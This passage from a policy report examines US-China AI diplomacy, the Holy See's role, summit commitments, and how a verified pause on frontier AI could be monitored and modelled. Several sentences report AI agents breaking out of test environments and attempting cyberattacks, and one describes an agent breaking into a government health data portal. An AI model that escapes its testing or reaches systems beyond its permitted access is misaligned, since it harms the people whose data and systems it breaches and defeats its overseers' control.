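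Beijing's willingness to talk about bishops is therefore weak evidence that it would listen to the Holy See on AI. The agreement gives the Chinese government influence it wants over who leads a religious community inside China. It would gain nothing comparable by letting a pope affect how fast Chinese companies build AI models.

### Access to the companies, and moral cover

The Holy See has better access to American AI companies than to the Chinese government. For more than a decade, the Church has brought industry and religious leaders together at the Minerva Dialogues. At the presentation of the encyclical in May, Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah sat three seats from the pope. The Star's *To understand Pope Leo's efforts on AI* (2026) described the Vatican's invitation to a business executive as rare.

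Olah said that every frontier laboratory, including his own, works under "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (quoted in Wagman, 2026). He asked religious communities, scholars and governments to be "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". His admission is useful to Leo because it comes from inside the industry and supports Leo's view that good intentions are not enough.

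The invitation was also useful to Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer. The Fudan researchers say that the Holy See can give AI companies "moral legitimacy", and a seat near the pope looks like a strong endorsement. Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the Trump administration (PBS, 2026), so the invitation could also look as if the Holy See was taking sides in an American dispute.

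Before the encyclical came out, representatives of Anthropic's competitors Meta, Google and Amazon met Leo briefly at an event on protecting children. They then met privately with Vatican officials for several hours to discuss how the encyclical would deal with AI, according to a *Politico* report that the Fudan researchers cite.

The encyclical criticises the concentration of power in private hands, so it does not treat the companies gently. The Rome Call of 2020 more clearly gives companies moral cover, because nobody checks whether signatories follow its principles or punishes those that don't. Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Salesforce have all signed it.

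It is harder to show that access has changed what companies do. In June, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to National Catholic Register's *Anthropic Urges 'Pause' or 'Slowdown' of AI Development After Leo's Encyclical*. The headline connects the statement to the encyclical, and the timing makes some influence possible. But the company also had reasons of its own. Its stated worry was that AI might surpass human abilities before anyone was ready, and it wanted a slowdown only if others joined.

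The danger of moral cover would grow if the Holy See kept giving a platform to a company that had broken its promises. Hearing from outside experts reduces that danger, because the Vatican needs people who can tell it when a company's account is incomplete. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who spoke with Leo in October, have called for much stricter limits than the companies want.

### What the Holy See has achieved on weapons

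For decades, the Holy See has supported limits on technologies it does not possess. Will Jones of the Future of Life Institute told National Catholic Register that the Holy See's work on nuclear proliferation and human cloning had helped countries cooperate, but its record is more mixed than he suggests.

| Issue | The Holy See's part | Result | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Signed the 1997 ban treaty at once and ratified it within three months | About 160 states belong | Neither has joined |
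| Human cloning | Campaigned for a complete ban | A non-binding UN declaration in 2005 | The United States voted for it and China against |
| Cluster munitions | Belonged to the small group of states that led the negotiations | A ban treaty in 2008, with more than 100 members | Neither has joined |
| Nuclear weapons | Ratified the 2017 ban treaty on the day it opened for signature | In force since 2021, with more than 70 members | Neither has joined |
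| Autonomous weapons | Has called for a ban at UN talks since they began in 2014 | No treaty by the start of 2026 | Neither has accepted a broad ban |

The landmine treaty did the most good. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and the legal trade in mines almost stopped. The United States never joined, but it has hardly used mines since 1991. The Holy See was one supporter among many. Canada led the negotiations, a coalition of campaign groups brought survivors to meet diplomats, and the governments involved moved the talks out of a UN forum where any one country could block a decision. It also helped that most armies could manage without mines.

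Rivalry later weakened even this treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all of which border Russia, announced that they would leave it because of the Russian threat, although they had accepted the moral case against mines for years. Their decision weakens the case that moral teaching alone can hold back AI.

The nuclear ban has had less effect because no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. The Holy See has clearly opposed these weapons. Francis condemned possessing them as well as using them, and Leo rejects the belief that security requires nuclear deterrence. Love notes that no nuclear-armed state is currently negotiating disarmament. The treaty may strengthen the stigma against nuclear weapons, but it has not eliminated any warheads.

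Leo's encyclical calls for a shared international framework to curb the race in military AI, which gives the Holy See's diplomats a stronger text to cite in the talks on autonomous weapons. But states decide by consensus in those talks, so the countries most interested in building the weapons can still prevent a ban.

The Holy See has had most success when many smaller states could act without the great powers. That approach is poorly suited to frontier AI because the United States and China produce almost all of it. If 120 states without frontier laboratories agreed never to train a frontier model, very little would change.

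### What could work for AI?

The Holy See has its best chance of influencing Washington through American voters and legislators. About a fifth of American adults are Catholic, and the politicians Leo addressed in August can write laws. He also reaches people well beyond the Church, and his post about the encyclical drew more than 21 million views within days, according to New Lines Magazine. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so Leo may do less to change their minds than to make caution respectable among conservatives, who might distrust the same message from a Democrat or an AI company.

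So far there is little evidence that the encyclical has affected policy. Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo XIV's New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent* points out that, within days of the encyclical's presentation, Vance quoted it to Air Force cadets and Trump signed the AI order he had earlier refused to sign. The newsletter, which supports the pope, credits him with changing the mood in Washington. But White House staff had drafted the order before the encyclical appeared, in response to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the final version remained voluntary. Vance's speech is better evidence that the encyclical has reached the administration, but it doesn't show that the administration is willing to regulate the industry.

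Smaller states could matter more for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, because some of them control things the race depends on. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, Taiwan has TSMC's factories, and Malaysia has data centres. Together they could slow both powers, but they would have to resist heavy American pressure. The encyclical has not led any government to propose using the supply chain in this way.

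The Holy See helped to negotiate one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it under Joe Biden. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security, does not limit the pace of development and does not include China. This suggests that the Holy See can more easily help to write rules for the use of AI than rules for the race to develop it.

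The Vatican is good at convening experts, which takes few resources. In May it created an AI commission with members from seven of its institutions, the first body to coordinate the Church's work on the subject, according to Fortune (2026). The commission shares information and sets policy for the Vatican's own use of AI, so it is not a negotiating team. Meetings of experts can still help if governments later adopt their proposals, but this has not yet happened for the AI race.

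The most ambitious idea is for the Vatican to host talks between the United States and China. It did something similar in 2014, when Francis wrote to Barack Obama and Raúl Castro, and Vatican officials received both delegations before the United States and Cuba restored relations. But both of those governments already wanted an agreement. Leo offered to host talks between Russia and Ukraine at the Vatican, but later admitted that the Holy See lacked the political leverage to get the two sides to negotiate.

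Victor Gaetan, who writes about Vatican diplomacy, does not expect the encyclical to lead to mediation. In mid-2026 he saw no evidence that either power wanted to negotiate restraint, and he thought it might take a disaster to change that. Washington and Beijing also need a go-between less than Washington and Havana did, because they have embassies and their leaders meet. In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to explore a way to notify each other about AI incidents that affect national security. The Vatican had no known part in that agreement.

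## What have the two governments agreed on AI so far?

Since 2023 the United States and China have both accepted a few commitments on AI, and none of them limits how fast either country develops it. The two governments have promised to talk and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have also said that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments is a treaty, and for some of them the only evidence is what one government said after a meeting.

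### From Bletchley to Lima

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration there, which Hajdari describes as the world's first international agreement on AI safety. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental. They promised to study the risks together and to base their policies on the evidence. The declaration has no legal force and did not require anyone to stop or delay anything.

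Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco, and the two sides agreed to start government talks on AI. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

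Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included these points in their accounts of the meeting, so both clearly accepted them.

The nuclear statement is narrow. A military could still use AI to interpret radar warnings or suggest targets, as long as a person made the final decision. The two leaders also did not set up a way to check compliance, and an outsider could hardly inspect a nuclear command system to see which steps a computer performs.

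### A new dialogue in 2026

The talks resumed under Donald Trump. He and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Center for International Security and Strategy, Tsinghua University, 2026). In September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

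These talks were part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called them the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI under that arrangement. Combining the two subjects gives AI the attention of officials with direct access to both leaders, but a new tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks. At the Washington summit that followed, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months.

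Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and a one-page statement from China's foreign ministry agree on the main results of the visit. The countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that, according to the Chinese statement, the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them.

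The American and Chinese accounts use different terms for AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Chinese officials kept writing "artificial intelligence", and Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the next summit used the new term in describing Trump's remarks but not Xi's. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about superintelligence.

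### How would the incident channel work?

If an American company's AI agents broke out of a test and started attacking computers in Shanghai, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A quick warning from Washington could prevent that, provided someone in Beijing received and believed it.

OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, compared the idea to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Slow communication between Washington and Moscow had made the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 more dangerous. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments signed an agreement to set up a direct line, which carried written messages rather than calls and was working by August.

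The AI channel has taken longer, and it isn't clear whether it works yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV by early October that he understood it was already in operation. But Bessent, the official in charge, said the two countries were still building it, in a speech that Sputnik's Chinese service reported on 11 November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

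A government also has to know about an incident before it can warn another government. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a health data portal run by an Australian government agency. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September, and Information Age reported in November that the Australian government had not learned of the breach until September. If the portal had been Chinese, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped during those three months unless OpenAI had told Washington.

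China has sometimes declined American calls. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Bessent considered the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

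In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The longer Chinese version adds that Trump proposed closer cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. Neither version mentions military AI.

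Xi had already used his phrase about human control in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, so it was not a concession to Trump. The phrase is broad enough to cover a chatbot or a factory robot, so it is no substitute for a specific promise about armed forces.

Both governments published the promise about nuclear weapons after Lima, but only the United States described a promise about wider military decisions after Shenzhen. This makes it easier for China to deny later that it made one. Official accounts of summits leave out a great deal, so Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

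"Major" and "involved" both need definitions. In September, CNN reported an incident, retold by CCTV, in which American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Just before they acted, an officer looked into the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. People were involved throughout, so if the officer had trusted the report, the boarding would have gone ahead on false information and still met the standard Bessent described.

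Trump and Xi disagreed openly about international AI rules. Trump warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). New US restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day.

### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the two governments held the talks they had planned for November. On 17 November EconoTimes described them as still to come. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next dialogue was set for that month, but did not say whether it had happened.

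The leaders' own meeting may have counted as the next "exchange". The White House had promised only that this would occur by November, and Yonhap took it to mean the Shenzhen summit. If so, the round produced Xi's general statement about human control and whatever Bessent was describing. Officials may also have met privately. Trump and Xi had agreed to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit of large economies in Florida.

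### Agreements in wider forums

After Bletchley, South Korea, France and India hosted further AI summits. The Seoul summit in May 2024 came closest to a limit on development. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu, promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But each company sets its own levels, the promise is voluntary, and no government is a party to it. The two governments were further apart by the Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed the closing statement and the United States and Britain refused.

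In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI each year and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern the technology. Neither body can impose rules. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, but the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

China has meanwhile set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Hajdari reports that its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, which fits China's strategy of spreading AI widely. The organisation could help China gather support for its preferred rules, but it cannot arrange mutual restraint between the two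 leading powers because the United States is not a member.

The newest proposal comes from Britain, which will lead the G20 in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain wants G20 members, which include the United States and China, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham's outline does not include a limit on AI development, though disclosure and independent checks could one day help governments verify one.

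### What do the commitments limit?

| Meeting | What the two governments accepted | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Studying the risks of AI together | Nothing beyond a promise to talk |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint text | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Use of AI in weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new government dialogue | Nothing beyond a promise to talk |
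| Washington, September 2026 | A further round of talks and a channel for incidents | Nothing beyond a promise to talk and to give warnings |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions, by the American account | Use of AI in weapons |

None of these commitments prohibits a laboratory in either country from training a model ten times larger than any that exists and using it to design the next one. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six companies in September doesn't prohibit this either.

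### Why nuclear and military use came first

Neither government gave up much at Lima. A state that let a computer launch nuclear weapons would gain a few minutes at most and risk destroying itself by mistake. In the worked example earlier, a state that expected a very damaging disaster did best by holding back, no matter what its rival did. Nuclear launch is probably such a case, so each side could make the promise without trusting the other or checking on it. States still have some incentive to automate, however. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help it retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders, and a country that fears a surprise attack could be tempted to build something similar.

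Rules on military decisions also do not affect which country leads in AI. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition, meaning that it would hold while the two countries went on competing. A limit on training is harder to agree on, partly because it would directly affect who is ahead. Presidents also command their armed forces and can require an officer to approve every launch, whereas private companies do most of the work on frontier models.

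The two countries also had more practice at talking about these subjects. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run unofficial meetings on AI in national security since October 2019. Discussing them on a Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman said such talks depend on "mutual interest" because the governments do not trust each other. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend copying the regular talks the two militaries hold about encounters at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. Even so, China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024.

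Agreement on military AI remains limited. Both governments accept that the decision to use nuclear weapons should not be automated, but they have kept their freedom to automate most other military decisions. In February 2026, both declined to join a declaration on the responsible military use of AI that 35 governments endorsed at a summit in Spain. A few weeks earlier, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered American forces to become "AI-first" and called military AI a race that the United States would win.

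The two governments have agreed only where neither would lose ground, which fits the claim that rivalry works against restraint. But neither has publicly proposed a joint limit on development to the other, so the record does not show that distrust defeated one. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) write in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down".

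As a smaller next step, Abiri suggests that the governments discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system, because a channel for incidents helps only after something has gone wrong. Such a rule could delay a release without capping anyone's capabilities, and both countries already review some models before release. But the American reviews are voluntary, and an agreement making them compulsory would be close to the kind of international regulation that Trump rejected in Shenzhen.

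## What stands in the way of a joint limit on AI development?

A joint limit would have to hold back work that either government thinks could put it ahead, which no agreement between the United States and China has done so far. In mid-September 2026, analysts doubted that the two countries would agree to such a limit soon. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, noted that Trump was not interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Singer thought Beijing's refusal might soften once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) added in its headline that the two leaders shouldn't be ruled out either.

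### Unequal positions

If both countries stopped AI development tomorrow, the United States would stay four to nine months ahead for as long as the freeze lasted, and it would also have far more chips. Chinese officials could see such a treaty as making China's second place permanent. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists tend to distrust agreements with a technologically stronger country, partly because of the "unequal treaties" that China signed in the nineteenth century.

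*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) accepts that China will not agree to a pacing deal on those terms. It argues that Washington must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", or restricting the supplies that Chinese AI depends on, to get a deal that slows both countries.

The United States could make China more willing to accept a limit by threatening to widen the American lead if China refuses. Suppose China is six months behind and expects to be only four months behind in two years. A deal that holds the gap at six months would leave China worse off than refusing. But if Washington could cut off enough chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing to widen the gap to 18 months, China would be better off accepting the same deal.

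Washington probably has some of the power this requires, since Moonshot reportedly expects much slower releases if it loses access to Nvidia chips abroad. But *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. China can also retaliate. It controls about 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and restricted their export in 2025, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out.

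The larger risk is that threatening to throttle China's AI industry would damage trust. Many Chinese commentators already think that American talk of AI safety is a cover for containing China, and such a threat would seem to confirm this. China might sign an agreement in response, but a government that signs under pressure has more reason to cheat and less reason to believe that the pressure will stop.

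Washington would also have to be willing to trade its controls away. A May analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects any exchange of "chips for safety" and calls a grand bargain with China "neither realistic nor desirable". In early December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American controls as at a crossroads between deal-making with China and strict enforcement. Salib's proposal needs both, because a threat is useful only if Washington can carry it out and will drop it once China agrees.

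The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that pacing AI development requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. An article on Townhall, a conservative website, similarly argues that a shared threat can hold an arrangement together without trust. Such motives may be enough to get two governments to sign an agreement. Whether they comply depends on exactly what they have promised and whether each can detect the other's violations.

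### What would the limit apply to?

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats pacing as controlling when developers reach a specified level of capability. Governments care about capability, but they can measure it only after a model exists, and good tests can differ by months on when a level was reached. Negotiators would therefore probably limit something easier to count.

| Cap on | What outsiders could check most easily | What it misses |
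|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size and running time of large computer clusters | Better algorithms, distillation, and extra computing when a model is in use |
| Total chips | Factory output and deliveries | Better algorithms, and what the chips are doing |
| Automated AI research | Records inside the companies | Research by people, and unrecorded use of AI |
| Deployment | The models on sale | Models that companies keep for themselves |

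A cap on training compute becomes looser as algorithms improve. Suppose both governments banned training runs above 10^26 operations, the figure in China's draft export controls, and the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months. After two years, developers could legally train models that would have needed eight times the limit when the ban began.

A cap on total chips is harder to evade than a cap on chips for one purpose, since training, research and customer service all use the same chips. But it would also limit harmless uses, such as reading hospital scans, and preserve the large American lead in chips.

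Limits on automated research would most directly address recursive self-improvement, but they would be hard to verify. A model that writes training code also writes ordinary software on the same machines, so an inspector would have to read a laboratory's internal records to tell which work it was doing.

Deployment is the easiest stage to observe but the least relevant to the worst dangers. Salib and Goldstein note that the models that broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks had not been released.

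Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, recommends restricting compute, algorithms and data together. AI progress depends on all three, so a lasting halt has to restrict research as well as chips. This would make some research a crime. Scher guesses that work at the frontier would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Banning such research would restrict people's freedom far more than limiting chips, and the ban would be much harder to verify.

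### What could inspectors see?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, watching the chips that countries declare, and finding the ones they hide.

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies make them. TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, only three firms make the high-speed memory these processors need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, but they would also need access to the Chinese factories that make chips for Huawei.

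Inspectors at a declared data centre could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check it against the operator's report. If doubts remained, they could have the power cut. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that on-site inspection could begin with today's technology, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is a common model for it. But inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also reports that the strictest kind of audit, designed to catch an operator who is actively deceiving the inspectors, is not yet feasible.

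Hidden data centres are the weak point in verifying a joint limit. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts supports roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, such a site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large facilities, located the buildings that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner.

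Hiding AI development will also become easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a site that needs 10 megawatts today would need about 2.5 megawatts for the same computing in three years. A government could generate power secretly, for instance with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres or training spread over many small clusters.

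Small experiments are almost impossible to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used fewer than eight H100s. Nobody knows how to find every group of eight chips. However, many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large model, so researchers eventually need bigger and more visible experiments.

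Secret AI projects may be easier to detect through their researchers than through their chips. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, and secret projects would have to recruit some of them. Governments could offer whistleblowers protection, money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. This approach will become less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about a secret project.

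An inspector who can confirm what a laboratory is training may also learn how to copy it. Scher suggests having an AI system read the laboratory's code and report only whether the code breaks the rules. For that to work, both governments would have to trust the system and be sure that the laboratory had shown it all the relevant code. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent".

### How long could a verified pause last?

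Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap shrinks. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

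ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops.

Under the agreement, both countries stop improving their models, so the gap between them stays the same, but they continue safety research and keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause therefore has more compute than one that starts early, and catches up faster.

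Gan then gives each country a payoff for each outcome. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that pauses while its rival cheats gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race.

Monitoring adds the missing penalty for cheating. If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with the race payoff of 1. With a probability p of getting caught, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is less than 2.5 once p exceeds about 32 percent. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of catching a country that cheats, but they must catch it before it catches up. The less time they have, the harder they must search, which costs more.

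| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Monthly detection rate needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | 0.70 |

Each country will pay for monitoring only while a joint pause is worth more to it than a race. In Gan's main example, the pause is no longer worth more after 18.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating at that point, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

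The date moves a great deal with the assumptions:

- Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.
- If a country needs two months to restart after it catches a cheat, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. The result is the same if compute doubles every three months.
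- If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, and inspectors can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.
- A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, too little time for any agreement unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

The last result complicates the problem of unequal positions, because letting China draw closer before a freeze would make a deal easier for Beijing to accept but give each side less time to respond to cheating. A cap on total chips might help, because in the model, growing compute shortens the response time.

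Gan also estimates how much a pause would reduce the danger. In the model, which uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A joint 12-month pause lowers it to 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for a year. If the leader paused alone for longer, the follower would overtake it, but a joint pause can last two years, which lowers the risk to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If the other country's AI remains dangerous after that, the risk is 79 percent even with the two-year joint pause.

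Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the particular payoffs. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and it leaves out the secrets a country might lose by letting inspectors in. It may matter more that the model counts a follower as having won once it secretly overtakes the paused leader, because in Gan's simulation the leader still reaches the final level first after the pause ends. The 18.9-month figure therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

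When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the scenario, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The dates are illustrative, but the more robust point is that an inspection system that is good enough at the start of a pause may become inadequate if chips keep accumulating. This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause for five years.

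### What if one country quits?

A government could also leave the agreement openly. In Gan's model, after a two-year pause, work that would have taken a country 12 months at full speed takes under four, because the country has many more chips by then. By comparison, other countries had almost four years to react to North Korea, which expelled nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

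If one country broke a joint limit, the other could restart its own programme, but that would bring back the race at a higher speed. Cutting off the violator's chip supplies would do little at first, since the chips already installed would keep working. Attacking its data centres could start a war between nuclear powers.

Koopmanschap and Barten favour gathering the chips in a small number of monitored sites, where operators can shut them all down from one place. Engineers could also design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. Either method would stop a company that broke the rules. Both are much weaker against a government that quits the agreement, because the data centres are on its territory and its soldiers can remove the inspectors. Licences would work only if someone outside the country controlled them, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to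 give its rival the power to shut down its data centres.

### Politics inside each country

An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can drop it just as easily, as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese government would have to consider that before giving anything up.

American conservatives and libertarians disagree about a deal. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, urges Trump and Xi to conclude a strong international agreement. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, accepts talks and voluntary norms. It says negotiators should avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs", but a joint limit would need both to work.

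The AI Futures Project suggests starting with American rules and extending them abroad later. But this reduces the American lead before China has committed to anything. Leicht adds that the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating a slowdown on their own.

A frightening event could change opinion in both capitals. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within a year of the crisis, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The paper adds that Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience. Waiting for such an event is a poor plan, because the first AI disaster might be too large to learn from.

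### Open-weight models and other countries

Because nobody can recall published weights, an agreement would have to cover their release. It could allow companies to publish weaker models and ban the release of any that can do advanced AI research. Scher includes this among the possible measures. But the boundary between the two groups would move as outsiders improved the published models. Beijing might also lose some influence. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives model weights away abroad so that it can sell the technology around them and make other countries dependent on it.

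Developers could also move to countries outside the agreement. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, August 2026) reported that the United States had greatly relaxed its AI export controls on the United Arab Emirates. If the United States and China paused, data centres in countries like the Emirates could become the best place to continue AI development.

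The two powers could refuse to supply chips to any country that stayed out of a joint limit. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 similarly restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members, and almost every country eventually joined. A chip embargo would work well while frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, but it would become less effective as fewer, older chips became sufficient.

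### Lessons from two arms control treaties

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors observed the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country.

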